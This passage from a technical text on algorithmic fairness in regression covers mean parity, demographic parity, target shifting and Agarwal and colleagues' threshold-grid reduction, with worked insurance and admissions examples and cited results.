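Bounded group loss also survives if the loss is convex, as squared error and absolute error are. By Jensen's inequality, the loss of an average prediction is then at most the average of the losses:

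ℓ(y, f̄(x)) ≤ Σ_f Q(f)·ℓ(y, f(x)).

Suppose two equally likely models predict claims of €400 and €600 for a driver whose claims turn out to be €700. Their squared errors are 90,000 and 10,000, which average 50,000. The average prediction of €500 has a squared error of 40,000. The difference of 10,000 is the variance of the two predictions. Because variance is never negative, averaging never raises any group's expected squared error, and lowers it wherever the models disagree.

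The inequality can fail if the loss is not convex. Suppose the loss counts predictions that are wrong by more than €150. For this driver, the average is always wrong by more than that, while a random draw is only half the time. A similar problem can arise in Fairlearn, which clips predictions to a range set by the user before it measures the loss. Clipping each model's prediction before averaging keeps the guarantee.

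Demographic parity is different because it restricts the whole distribution of predictions. In this example, averaging destroys it completely:

| Predictor | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0 for everyone | 0 for half, 1 for the other half |
| Model 2 | 1 for everyone | Same as model 1 |
| Fair coin between the models for each person | 0 or 1, equally often | 0 or 1, equally often |
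| Average of the models | 0.5 for everyone | 0 for half, 1 for the other half |

With the coin, both groups have the same distribution of predictions. The averaged prediction still satisfies mean parity, since both groups average 0.5, but a cut-off at 0.6 would select nobody from group a and half of group b. The coin also has to be tossed separately for each person, because a single toss for the whole population would give everyone in group a the same prediction.

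Checking that each model satisfies demographic parity on its own is not enough. Suppose both models predict 0 for half of each group and 1 for the other half. If they agree about everyone in group b and disagree about everyone in group a, their average gives the bottom row of the table.

Cotter and colleagues tested averaging on six regression tasks. They divided the range of predictions into ten equal parts and required the share of the protected group in each part to be within 1 percentage point of the share of the whole population. For each method, the table gives the largest change in any of the differences between these shares on test data when that method replaced the random mixture.

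| Data set | Averaging | Hashing | Variable binning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and crime | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| COMPAS | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Law school | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Adult | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Wikipedia comments | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Business listings | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

Cotter and colleagues conclude that averaging fails on four of the data sets, but they count any departure from the mixture as a failure, including a change in squared error. By Jensen's inequality, averaging can only lower the squared error. On the law school data, where this error changed most, the parity measure moved by only 0.02. The Wikipedia comments were the only data set on which averaging was clearly worse than hashing for parity. The damage in the coin example can therefore happen in practice, but it is often much smaller.

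Variable binning treats neighbours more smoothly than hashing does, but it changed the parity measure at least as much as hashing on every data set. An insurer that needs demographic parity could instead use a hash to choose which model prices each customer. Identical customers would then pay the same, but two customers whose annual mileage differs by one kilometre could still get quotes of €400 and €600.

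## Equalising average predictions

Mean parity, the rule that groups have equal average predictions, is the same as demographic parity for a yes/no model, but the two can be far apart when a model predicts amounts. Suppose an insurer predicts yearly claims costs for two groups, which make up 60% and 40% of its customers:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | €276 for everyone | €126 for half, €426 for the other half |
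| Average prediction | €276 | €276 |
| Share above €400 | 0% | 50% |

Mean parity holds exactly, but if the insurer turned away everyone with a prediction above €400, it would reject half of group 2 and nobody in group 1. Wei, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Mean Parity Fair Regression in RKHS*, prove that the disparity in averages never exceeds the disparity in distributions. They measure the disparity in distributions by how far, on average, a group's predictions would have to move to match the overall distribution. In the table this distance is €60 for group 1 and €90 for group 2, while the disparity in averages is zero.

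Papers on insurance sometimes mix up the two rules. Boonen, Fan and Quan (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing*, define demographic parity as equal average premiums and say that this implies independence from the protected attribute. In fact, independence implies equal averages, but not the reverse. They measure parity by dividing women's average predicted premium by men's, so the table above would get a perfect score of 1.

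Mean parity is still a reasonable goal for someone who mainly cares how much each group pays in total, and it is much easier to impose.

### Least squares with shifted targets

In classification, the multipliers added a cost to each approval, and the cost depended on the applicant's group. In regression they add δ_a to the loss for each unit of prediction in group a. As before, these amounts average to zero over the population, so Σₐ pₐδₐ = 0. With squared loss, the base learner has to minimise the average of

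(Y − f(X))² + δ_A·f(X).

Completing the square gives

(Y − f(X))² + δ_A·f(X) = (Y − δ_A/2 − f(X))² + δ_A·Y − δ_A²/4.

Both sides of the equation expand to Y² − 2Y·f(X) + f(X)² + δ_A·f(X). The last two terms on the right of the equation don't contain f, so the base learner can ignore them. It then fits ordinary least squares with Y − δ_A/2 as the target instead of Y, which requires no weights or special software.

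Suppose actual claims average €300 in group 1 and €240 in group 2, and €276 overall. If a linear model includes the group as an input, least squares reproduces the average target in each group. Lowering every target in group 1 by €24 and raising every target in group 2 by €36 therefore makes both groups' predictions average €276. In the formula, δ₁ = 48 and δ₂ = −72, and 0.6·48 − 0.4·72 = 0 as required. Differences within a group stay the same, so a customer whose prediction was €50 above the group's average is still €50 above it.

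This correction raises the mean squared error by 0.6·24² + 0.4·36² = 864 squared euros. Closing only half the gap halves the shifts and raises the error by a quarter as much, 216, so closing the second half adds three times as much error as closing the first. Wei and colleagues prove a general version of this result for models that take the attribute as an input. The best model with any intermediate gap is a weighted average of the ordinary model and the parity model, so a user can fit both once and blend their predictions.

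We don't need the exponentiated-gradient loop for a linear model, because the gap between the groups' average predictions falls in proportion to the shift, so we can solve for the right shift directly. This also gives a single model, with no random draws. With decision trees, the gap doesn't change as smoothly, so we would still need the loop.

### Without the attribute as an input

If the model can't use group membership as an input, it can't subtract €24 from every prediction in group 1. It can fit the shifted targets only to the extent that the other features predict group membership.

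Let G be 1 for customers in group 1 and 0 for the others, let p = 0.6 be group 1's share, and let q(x) be the least-squares prediction of G from the features. If we lower the targets by s·(G − p), the gap between the groups' average targets shrinks by s. Least-squares predictions are linear in the targets, so each customer's prediction changes from f(x) to

f(x) − s·(q(x) − p).

How much this narrows the gap in predictions depends on how far the groups' averages of q are apart. That difference is Cov(q, G)/(p(1 − p)). The residual G − q is uncorrelated with q, so Cov(q, G) = Var(q), and the difference is

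Var(q)/(p(1 − p)) = R²,

the share of the variance in group membership that the features explain. A target shift of s therefore closes only s·R² of the gap. (If the group is an input, R² = 1 and we are back at the earlier result.)

Suppose that without the attribute, predictions still average €284 in group 1 and €264 in group 2, and that R² = 0.2. To close this €20 gap, we have to shift the two groups' targets by 20/0.2 = €100 relative to each other, by lowering them by €40 in group 1 and raising them by €60 in group 2. The table shows how this changes some customers' predictions.

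| Customer | Value of q | Change in prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Average of group 1 | 0.68 | −€8 |
| Average of group 2 | 0.48 | +€12 |
| Group 2 customer who resembles group 1 | 0.90 | −€30 |
| Group 1 customer who resembles group 2 | 0.30 | +€30 |

The discount goes to people whose features are typical of group 1, whichever group they belong to. If group 1 is men and men tend to have more powerful cars, a woman with a powerful car gets a discount and a man with a small car pays extra. In the German motor contracts, the ban could raise the premium charged for engine power, but mean parity lowers it, possibly below what powerful cars cost to insure.

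Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri (2026), in *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It*, give the cost of this correction. With a gap of Δ between the groups' average predictions, removing it raises the mean squared error by at least

p(1 − p)·Δ²/R².

In the example, the increase in mean squared error is 0.24·400/0.2 = 480, five times the increase from removing the same €20 gap by shifting each group's predictions directly. The increase is never more than the variance of the original predictions, which is the increase from predicting the same amount for everyone. It stays bounded even as R² approaches zero, because features that reveal nothing about the group can't produce a gap either.

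The same formula holds for nonlinear models if R² measures everything the features can predict about the group, including nonlinear patterns. A more flexible model can then reach parity with a smaller increase in error. Hounzinhin and colleagues give an example with two independent features, X₁ and X₂, each equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability. The outcome is X₁, and the probability of belonging to group 1 is 0.5 + 0.2X₁ + 0.2X₁X₂. A linear model cannot use the product X₁X₂, so it can reach parity only by ignoring X₁, which raises its squared error by 1, the whole variance of the outcome. A model that uses the product can predict the group better, and its squared error rises by only 0.5 when it reaches parity.

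Their application was tutoring software that predicts whether a student will answer the next question correctly. With a neural network, removing the gap from the predictions raised the Brier score (the mean squared error of a predicted probability) by 0.021 on average. They also tried to estimate this increase before using the correction. On the Eedi data set of students' answers, the measured increase fell inside the estimated range in all five splits, although the ranges were one to two times as wide as the increase itself. The reduction in the gap held for new classes in four of the five splits.

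Even a rise of 0.021 can matter, because the errors within a group all go in the same direction. On average, the model now predicts too much success for the students who are behind. If the tutor offers help when predicted success is low, those students get less help than before. Equal averages can therefore hurt the weaker group when the prediction determines who gets help. In pricing, by contrast, lowering a group's average prediction directly lowers what the group pays.

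### Linear regression with zero correlation

Equalising averages in regression predates the reduction. Calders, Karim and colleagues (2013) were the first to study linear regression with constraints on the effect of an attribute such as sex. They derived the models that minimise squared error when either the average predictions or the average residuals must be equal across groups, and they allowed for the part of a gap that other, legitimate attributes explain.

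With two groups, equal averages are equivalent to zero correlation between the prediction and the attribute, since Cov(f, G) = p(1 − p)·Δ. For an attribute such as age, zero correlation is a weaker condition than equal averages. An insurer could charge €400 at ages 20 and 70 and €200 at age 45, and if the three ages were equally common, price and age would be uncorrelated. *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (2026) handles such attributes by training a second model to estimate the average prediction at each value of the attribute and penalising variation in that average.

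Johnson, Foster and Stine (2016), in *Impartial Predictive Modeling*, equalise average predictions across groups by subtracting from each feature the part that group membership predicts. For example, the model uses the difference between a borrower's education and the average education of that borrower's group. In their illustration with 1,000 invented loans, group 1 has 550 borrowers, mostly with low education, and group 2 has 450, mostly with high education. The table shows the predicted default rates.

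| Model | Low education, group 1 / group 2 | High education, group 1 / group 2 | Gap between averages | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with group | 50% / 40% | 20% / 10% | 24.5 points | 0.1915 |
| Ordinary, without group | 47.5% / 47.5% | 12.5% / 12.5% | 17.0 points | 0.1934 |
| Equal averages, with group | 39% / 53.5% | 9% / 23.5% | 0 | 0.2064 |
| Equal averages, without group | 33.5% / 33.5% | 33.5% / 33.5% | 0 | 0.2228 |

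Shifting the targets produces exactly the third row, lowering group 1's predictions by 11 points and raising group 2's by 13.5. In the last row, education is the only input left, so the model can equalise the averages only by predicting the same rate for everyone. Education explains about 24% of the variance in group membership, so the cost formula gives 0.2475·0.170²/0.242, or about 0.029, which matches the difference between the second row and the last.

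The third row looks odd, because at each level of education group 2 defaults less often but gets the higher prediction. Johnson and colleagues say this makes sense only if one believes that unfair barriers caused the difference in education. On that view, a highly educated member of group 1 has overcome more than a highly educated member of group 2. They compare this approach to universities that judge applicants' test scores against those of others from the same state. Someone who considers the difference in education legitimate would prefer another of their models, which includes the group in the regression when estimating the effect of education but leaves it out when making predictions. This model predicts default rates of 45.5% for low education and 15.5% for high education, and a gap of about 15 points remains between the groups' average predictions.

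Later work extended the linear approach. Komiyama, Takeda and colleagues, in *Nonconvex Optimization for Regression with Fairness Constraints*, handle several protected attributes at once by capping the share of the variance in the predictions that the attributes explain. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) applies a similar cap to data with far more features than examples. Agarwal and colleagues considered zero correlation too limited a form of independence, so their 2019 extension of the reduction constrains the whole distribution of predictions.

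### The case for using the attribute openly

In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) object to any method that uses the protected attribute in training but withholds it from the finished model. They call such methods "disparate learning processes". The exponentiated-gradient reduction is one when A is not a feature.

Their main theorem concerns yes/no decisions. If the share of each group that a lender approves is fixed, the most accurate choice is to approve the people in each group who are most likely to repay, which means using a separate cut-off for each group. A group-blind model with the same approval rates cannot be more accurate, because it either makes the same choices or replaces some of those people with others from the same group who are less likely to repay.

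If the features fully identify the group, a flexible enough group-blind model can infer each person's group and treat the groups differently without using the attribute directly. If they identify it only partly, the model favours people who resemble members of the disadvantaged group. Lipton and colleagues demonstrate this with 2,000 simulated job applicants. Past hiring depended only on work experience, which averaged 11 years for men and 5 for women. The data also included hair length. A group-blind method by Zafar and co-authors nearly equalised the hiring rates by rewarding long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience whom the old rule would have hired.

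The second experiment used about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had almost equal admission rates, so Lipton and colleagues created a bias by changing 25% of the admitted women's labels to rejections. The other features predicted sex only slightly better than chance. The group-blind method changed 43 decisions from admission to rejection, and 5 of those applicants were women, so the method can harm members of the group it is supposed to help. Women's admission rate rose from 71.4% of men's to 77.6%, the most the method could achieve. Separate cut-offs reached 78.3% with the same accuracy, and about 100% if accuracy could fall by up to one more percentage point.

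They then repeated the comparison on five public data sets. The selection ratio in the table is the protected group's selection rate divided by the other group's. The cut-offs in the last column have the same accuracy as the group-blind model.

| Data set | Ordinary model: ratio (accuracy) | Group-blind method: ratio (accuracy) | Separate cut-offs: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 31% (85%) | 29% (85%) | 53% |
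| Marketing | 82% (89%) | 102% (89%) | 100% |
| Credit | 88% (82%) | 85% (74%) | 100% |
| Employee attrition | 65% (87%) | 69% (86%) | 100% |
| Customer attrition | 49% (80%) | 84% (79%) | 100% |

Part of the difference comes from the particular method, which limits a correlation as a substitute for the real constraint. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge this is only an approximation, and on the income and credit data it didn't even improve the ratio. The reduction, which they did not test, constrains the selection rates directly and might have done better. It still couldn't beat the best separate cut-offs, because the theorem covers every group-blind model. But the theorem assumes we know each person's true probability of the outcome, and with little data from one group, the estimated cut-offs may be poor.

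Lipton and colleagues also suspected that group-blind models work by estimating the attribute. *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (2024) reports that later work proved this for classification. For mean parity in regression, it follows directly from the formula f(x) − s·(q(x) − p), because the whole correction is a multiple of the estimated group membership. Lipton and colleagues point out that this creates an awkward incentive, since a company can improve its results by collecting features that predict only the protected attribute. In the euro example, a new feature that doubled R² to 0.4 without changing the predicted claims would halve the error that parity adds, from 480 to 240.

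*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds the concern that enforcing parity with a group-blind admissions model could discourage women from entering fields where they are already rare. The model can reach parity by favouring applicants in fields that more women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those in male-dominated fields, such as machine learning. This puts women who apply to study machine learning at a disadvantage.

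The main reply, made in the 2024 paper on the unawareness framework, is that using the attribute directly may be illegal, or that the attribute may be unknown at the time of the prediction. Lipton and colleagues accept that the law is a constraint, but they doubt that hiding the attribute always satisfies it. In US employment law, intentional discrimination through a proxy also counts as disparate treatment, so a model that reconstructs sex from other features could be suspect on the same grounds as one that uses sex openly. An insurer that may not price by sex therefore has to choose between a group-blind correction, which gives some of the discounts to the wrong people, and leaving the gap in place.

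## Equalising the whole distribution of predictions

Under mean parity, groups can still have very different shares of people above a cut-off. *Fair Regression*, the 2019 extension of the reduction, closes this gap. In it Agarwal and colleagues require full demographic parity, which for a number means

P[f(X) ≥ z | A = a] = P[f(X) ≥ z] for every group a and every z.

The shares above each threshold z determine the whole distribution, so if those shares are equal across groups, the distributions are too. Any cut-off later applied to f then gives decisions that satisfy demographic parity. This matters because lenders and admissions officers often prefer a score to a recommended decision, and the model's designer can't know in advance which cut-off they will choose.

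### Slack as a distance between distributions

As in classification, each group gets some slack. The rule becomes

|P[f(X) ≥ z | A = a] − P[f(X) ≥ z]| ≤ ε_a for every z.

The largest of these differences over all z is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the group's predictions and everyone's, which *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (2021) defines as the largest gap between two cumulative distribution functions. In the earlier insurance example, the model predicts €276 for all of group 1 (60% of the customers), €126 for half of group 2 and €426 for the other half.

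| Threshold | Group 1 at or above | Group 2 at or above | All customers at or above | Difference from all, group 1 / group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €200 | 100% | 50% | 80% | 0.20 / 0.30 |
| €400 | 0% | 50% | 20% | 0.20 / 0.30 |

The distances are therefore 0.20 and 0.30, although the averages are equal.

This distance is measured in shares of people, so it doesn't reflect how many euros separate their predictions. If group 2's predictions were €275 and €277, the distances would still be 0.20 and 0.30, though no two customers' predictions would differ by more than €2. Deza, Gómez and Atamtürk (2024), in *Fair and Accurate Regression*, mention two alternatives, the Wasserstein and Cramér distances. The Wasserstein distance is the average amount by which a group's predictions must move to match the overall distribution. In this example, it would fall from €60 and €90 to €0.40 and €0.60.

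A small Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance can also hide a lot of money. The difference between a group's average and the overall average is the area between the two curves:

E[f(X) | A = a] − E[f(X)] = ∫ (P[f(X) ≥ z | A = a] − P[f(X) ≥ z]) dz.

If predictions can range from 0 to €10,000, a slack of 0.01 only limits this area to €100, which is more than a third of an average prediction of €276. The slack is also loose for decisions about the few people with the highest predictions. If 6% of all customers are above a threshold, a slack of 0.05 allows the share of a group above it to be anywhere from 1% to 11%.

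### From one regressor to many yes/no questions

There are infinitely many constraints, one for every z, but the exponentiated-gradient loop can only handle a finite list. Agarwal and colleagues first scale outcomes and predictions to lie between 0 and 1. They then choose a grid of N equally spaced thresholds, α, 2α, and so on up to 1, where α = 1/N, and round every prediction down to the nearest threshold, or to 0 if it is below all of them. Rounded predictions can't lie strictly between two thresholds, so if the groups have equal shares above each of the N thresholds, they have equal shares above every z.

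This equalises the distribution of the rounded predictions only. Suppose N = 4 and the model predicts 0.26 for everyone in group 1 and 0.49 for everyone in group 2. Both round down to 0.25, so parity holds exactly. But applying a cut-off of 0.4 to the raw predictions would select everyone in group 2 and nobody in group 1.

Rounding down would make the predictions too low on average, so Agarwal and colleagues calculate the loss at the middle of each cell. A prediction anywhere from 0.5 up to 0.75 gets the loss of a prediction of 0.625. They also round each outcome, changing it by at most half a cell. The loss ℓ(y, u) must be 1-Lipschitz, so it changes by no more than the combined change in the outcome y and the prediction u. Together, the two roundings change the loss by at most α, which is 0.025 with 40 thresholds.

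That limit is pessimistic for squared error when predictions are good. If a prediction misses by 0.1, half the squared error is 0.005, and moving the prediction half a cell changes that loss by about 0.0013.

The next step is to treat the regressor as a classifier that answers N questions about each person:

h_f(x, z) = 1 if f(x) ≥ z, and 0 otherwise.

With N = 4 and f(x) = 0.6, the answers are yes at the thresholds 0.25 and 0.5, and no at 0.75 and 1. The share of a group with a yes at threshold z is a selection rate, so the 2018 method can already constrain it. The remaining step is to express the regression loss as a cost for each yes.

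### What it costs to cross a threshold

Imagine that the prediction starts in the lowest cell and climbs. Each time it crosses a threshold z, it moves from the middle of one cell to the middle of the next, and the loss changes. The cost of the crossing is N times this change:

c(y, z) = N·[ℓ(y, z + α/2) − ℓ(y, z − α/2)].

When we add up the crossings, the loss at every intermediate cell appears once with a plus and once with a minus and cancels out. The loss of the rounded prediction is therefore

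ℓ(y, α/2) + (1/N)·Σ_z c(y, z)·h_f(x, z).

The first term is the loss in the lowest cell, which doesn't depend on the model, so minimising the regression loss is the same as minimising the average cost of the yes answers over all people and thresholds. This is cost-sensitive classification again, with one row for each combination of person and threshold.

For half the squared error, ℓ(y, u) = (y − u)²/2, the cost has a very simple form:

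c(y, z) = (N/2)·[(z + α/2 − y)² − (z − α/2 − y)²] = (N/2)·2α(z − y) = z − y,

because Nα = 1. Crossing a threshold below the true outcome has a negative cost, which is a reward, and crossing one above it has a positive cost. The best prediction crosses every threshold below the outcome and then stops.

The table shows this for N = 4 and an outcome of 0.625. The last two columns add a penalty of 0.3 for crossing the threshold at 0.5. "Total" is the sum of the costs for a prediction that crosses this threshold but not the next one.

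| Threshold z | Cost z − y | Total | Cost with penalty | Total with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.375 | −0.375 | −0.375 | **−0.375** |
| 0.5 | −0.125 | **−0.5** | 0.175 | −0.2 |
| 0.75 | 0.125 | −0.375 | 0.125 | −0.075 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.3 |

Without the penalty the lowest total is −0.5, so the best prediction lies in the cell that starts at 0.5, and the middle of that cell is exactly 0.625. With the penalty, crossing 0.5 no longer pays, and the best prediction drops to the cell that starts at 0.25. (Agarwal and colleagues treat predictions above 1 as equal to 1, which lowers the cost at the top threshold from 0.375 to 0.156. The best cell stays the same.)

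### Where the penalty comes from

The penalty player now has a net multiplier λ_{a,z} for every group and every threshold. For a person in group A, the full cost of crossing z is

c(Y, z) + N·(λ_{A,z}/p_A − Σ_a λ_{a,z}),

where p_A is again the group's share of the training data. Apart from the factor N, the fairness term is the one from yes/no classification. The factor is there because the loss averages the costs over N thresholds, while each parity constraint applies in full at its own threshold.

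Suppose the two groups have equal size and too many people in group 1 have predictions above 0.5. With net multipliers of 0.0375 for group 1 and −0.0375 for group 2, the fairness term is 4·0.0375/0.5 = 0.3 in group 1 and −0.3 in group 2. The prediction for the person in the table, who is in group 1, moves down a cell. For someone in group 2 with an outcome of 0.375, crossing 0.25 changes the objective by −0.125, and the fairness term lowers the change from crossing 0.5 from 0.125 to 0.125 − 0.3 = −0.175. This person's best prediction therefore rises from the cell starting at 0.25 to the cell starting at 0.5.

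If the fairness term had the same value δ at every threshold, it would add about δ·f(X) to the loss. This is the same penalty per unit of prediction that produced mean parity, and it shifts every prediction in a group by the same amount. Separate multipliers for each threshold allow different corrections in different parts of the range. In the insurance example, mean parity already holds, so enforcing it would change nothing, but group 2 has too few predictions above €200 and too many above €400. The penalty player therefore rewards group 2 for crossing €200 and penalises it for crossing €400, which pulls both halves of the group towards the middle. It does the opposite in group 1, which spreads the predictions out.

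The rest of the loop is unchanged. It still returns a mixture of models, and averaging their predictions can break parity. Measuring all the constraints takes little computation, because the program sorts the predictions within each group and reads off the share above each threshold in one pass.

### Three ways to train the model

The expensive part of each round is finding the best model for the current costs. Agarwal and colleagues give three ways to do it.

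The direct way is to train a classifier on nN rows, with each of the n people appearing once for each of the N thresholds and the threshold z added as a feature. With 1,000 people and 40 thresholds, that makes 40,000 rows. The classifier must test whether f(x) is at least z, using the same function f at every threshold. An ordinary classifier that treated z like any other feature might output "no" at 0.25 and "yes" at 0.5, but no prediction can be both below 0.25 and at least 0.5. Learners that use gradient descent, such as logistic regression and neural networks, can usually be adapted to meet this requirement. Agarwal and colleagues used a linear model and a linear-programming solver. Their method is still approximate, because the solver minimises a convex substitute for the weighted count of mistakes.

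The second way needs only n rows and ordinary least squares. For each person, the program adds up the costs as in the table, finds the prediction with the lowest total, and uses it as the target instead of the true outcome. The target depends only on the person's rounded outcome and group. With 40 thresholds there are at most 80 rounded outcomes, so with two groups there are at most 160 distinct targets.

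This is a heuristic, because a target gives the location of the lowest total but not how much worse the alternatives are. In the worked example, a penalty of 0.10 at the threshold of 0.5 leaves the target where it was. A penalty of 0.13 moves it down a whole cell, and a penalty of 3 moves it no further. Least squares therefore treats the last two penalties alike, although the cost of crossing 0.5 keeps rising with the penalty. A learner that used the full costs would put more weight on keeping this person's prediction below 0.5 as the penalty grew.

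The third way keeps the targets but trains with the loss the user cares about, provided it is convex in the prediction. Each person becomes two copies with different labels, weighted so that the target is the best prediction for the pair. With logistic loss, a person with a target probability of 0.25 becomes a copy labelled 1 with weight 0.25 and a copy labelled 0 with weight 0.75. Like the second way, this has the weakness of reducing the cost curve to its lowest point.

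Agarwal and colleagues timed one call of each kind on 1,000 law students, using a machine with a 2.7 GHz processor.

| Training method | Model | Seconds per call |
|---|---|---|
| Classification on nN rows | Linear | 18.94 |
| Least squares on new targets | Linear | 3.48 |
| Least squares on new targets | Tree ensemble | 3.60 |
| Logistic loss on weighted copies | Linear | 3.62 |
| Logistic loss on weighted copies | Tree ensemble | 3.69 |

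A linear model and a tree ensemble take almost the same time, so most of the 3.5 seconds is probably spent preparing the targets rather than training. With two calls per round, 50 rounds would take about 32 minutes by classification and 6 minutes by least squares. The difference grows with the data because, in theory, the number of thresholds should rise with the square root of n, so 100 times as many people means 1,000 times as many rows for the classifier. Agarwal and colleagues ran the classification version only on data sets of about 2,000 examples, where the two heuristics mostly performed as well as it did.

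Deza and colleagues point out that, even with a single threshold and no regression loss, it is NP-hard to find the linear model that puts as few members of one group as possible above the threshold, relative to everyone. No known algorithm solves such a problem quickly in every case. The base learner faces this kind of cost-sensitive classification problem in each round, which is a reason to settle for heuristics. Deza and colleagues built an exact solver for fair linear regression on a grid of thresholds, but they describe problems with more than 100 observations as still daunting.

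Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan (2024), in *Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing*, timed whole runs instead of single calls. They used data sets of about 2,000 examples, trained on 80% of each, and repeated each run ten times.

| Data set | 2019 reduction, seconds per slack level | Chzhen and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Communities and crime | 378 | 5.9 |
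| Law school | 241 | 0.8 |
| Adult (predicting age) | 175 | 3.7 |

The times for the reduction varied a lot, with standard deviations of more than half the average. Chzhen and colleagues also use a grid and a multiplier for each threshold, but they train only two models, one to predict the outcome and one to predict the probability that a person belongs to each group. They then adjust only the multipliers, which requires neither retraining nor the true outcomes. Like the reduction, their method doesn't need a new person's group, but it depends on how well the second model estimates group membership.

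### The guarantee

For two groups and 40 thresholds there are 2·2·40 = 160 constraints. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the loop stops after at most

16B²·log(2|A|N + 1)/ν²

rounds, where B is again the cap on the multipliers, ν the tolerance and |A| the number of groups. With B = 10 and ν = 0.01, this is about 81 million rounds, compared with 26 million for a yes/no model. Doubling the number of thresholds to 80 adds only 14%, because N appears inside the logarithm. At two calls of 3.5 seconds per round, 81 million rounds would take about 18 years. The runs that Chzhen and colleagues timed finished in minutes, so the bound says little about practice.

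When the loop stops, the mixture's training loss, measured on the grid, is at most 2ν above that of any mixture that satisfies the constraints, and no constraint exceeds its slack by more than (2 + 2ν)/B. In classification the numerator was 1 + 2ν. It is larger here because the costs of single crossings can be anywhere from −1 to 1. For half the squared error, the tighter limit (0.5 + 2ν)/B also holds. The numerator only has to cover how much a mixture could lower its loss by violating the constraints, and half the squared error never exceeds 0.5.

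For new people from the same population, the theorem has the same form as in classification. With high probability, the mixture's loss exceeds that of the best fair mixture by at most Õ(n^(−β)), and for each group a and every z, the share of the group with predictions above z differs from the overall share by at most ε_a + Õ(n_a^(−β)).

The exponent β is at most 1/2, and n_a is the number of training examples in the group. This result requires the user to increase N and B as n^β, shrink ν as n^(−β), and widen the slack on the training data to allow for sampling error. The second limit covers every z, not only the thresholds on the grid, because it applies to the rounded predictions.

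The sampling error depends on how flexible the yes/no classifiers h_f are, and they can be much more flexible than the regressor f. A regressor whose predictions all lie between 0.499 and 0.501 can hardly fit any pattern in the outcomes. But it may still be able to put any chosen half of the people just above 0.5 and the other half just below, which makes the classifier at that threshold very flexible. The limits are also wide for small groups. With two groups, 40 thresholds and 95% confidence, the sampling error before adding the term for flexibility is about 0.44 in a group of 200 and about 0.044 in a group of 20,000.

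The proof again assumes a perfect base learner, which none of the three training methods provides. Chzhen and colleagues raise this objection and add that the algorithm isn't computationally efficient according to its own theory. They still call it the "gold standard" among general methods that enforce parity during training.

### Losses without limits

The theorem requires outcomes, predictions and losses to lie between 0 and 1, and the loss to be 1-Lipschitz. These conditions are easy to meet for a grade average but not for insurance claims, which have no natural maximum.

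An insurer could divide every amount by the largest claim in the data. If that claim is €1 million, 40 thresholds make cells €25,000 wide. A customer with expected claims of €276 falls in the lowest cell, as does almost every other customer. Their predictions all round to zero, so parity holds trivially. Cells of €10 would require 100,000 thresholds.

Capping claims at €10,000 reduces this to 1,000 thresholds, which raises the bound on the number of rounds by only about 60% compared with 40 thresholds. The classification version would still need 20 million rows for 20,000 customers, so in practice the insurer would have to use one of the heuristics. The cap also removes the part of each claim above €10,000 from the training data, so the model underestimates total costs and the insurer has to add the missing amount back separately.

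If the insurer keeps the original amounts, the program still runs, since any training set has a largest claim, but some of the guarantees weaken or fail. A mixture can violate parity by up to the range of the loss divided by B, plus 2ν/B. With losses of up to 1,000 instead of 1, B has to be about 1,000 times as large to give the same limit, and the bound on the number of rounds grows with the square of B. If the loss has no upper limit, no value of B can guarantee a given limit on the violation for every data set. The accuracy guarantee for new customers also fails, because one very large claim can dominate an average. The sampling limits on fairness still hold, because they concern shares of people, which lie between 0 and 1 whatever the loss.

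A loss that isn't Lipschitz can produce large rounding errors even when all amounts are bounded. The Poisson loss, common for counts of claims, is u − y·ln u for a predicted count u. Its slope is 1 − y/u, which is unbounded as u approaches zero. With an outcome of 1 and a grid of 100 thresholds, the loss changes at an average rate of about −1 across the threshold at 0.5 and about −50 across the one at 0.02. The rounding error near zero can therefore be far larger than α, however fine the grid. Agarwal and colleagues include Poisson regression among the tasks they cover, but only with outcomes and predictions restricted to a range where the slope is bounded, which for this form of the loss requires a minimum predicted count above zero.

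### Fewer thresholds, or none

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity*, regard the grid as a key limitation of the reduction, because it adds approximation error and another setting to tune. Their alternative starts with an ordinary model for each group and converts each prediction into a rank within the group. A single increasing function then turns ranks into final predictions. Ranks are evenly spread in every group, so the final predictions have the same distribution in every group, with no thresholds involved. Feng and colleagues choose the function that minimises the loss, and they apply this to Poisson, quantile and Huber losses. (Quantile loss estimates a chosen percentile, and Huber loss limits the influence of outliers.)

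The method ranks each person within their group, which requires knowing the group, so an insurer that may not price by sex can't use it. Unbounded slopes are also still partly a problem, because the result on how fast the method converges assumes that the derivatives of the loss are bounded.

*Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026) requires equal shares across groups only at a short list of chosen thresholds. An insurer that uses predictions only to refuse customers above €400 might need parity only at that threshold. Having fewer constraints can allow more accurate predictions, but parity is no longer guaranteed if someone later picks a different threshold.

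Very short lists of thresholds carry another risk. Deza and colleagues found that models trained with a constraint at a single threshold tend to place many predictions very close to it. A small change in someone's features then moves their prediction across the threshold, so a model that satisfied parity in training can violate it on new data. They address this by adding several equally spaced thresholds on either side, so a fine grid may be useful even when the user needs only the middle one.

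Software is a more immediate obstacle. Chzhen and colleagues found that Fairlearn had no demographic parity constraint for regression, and they got the code for their comparison from Agarwal and colleagues. For regression, Fairlearn instead limits the prediction error in each group, using a grid-search version of the other algorithm in the 2019 paper.

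## Bounding the error in every group

The rule that Fairlearn applies to regression is bounded group loss. Agarwal and colleagues define it as a limit ζ on the average loss in every group:

E[ℓ(Y, f(X)) | A = a] ≤ ζ for every group a.

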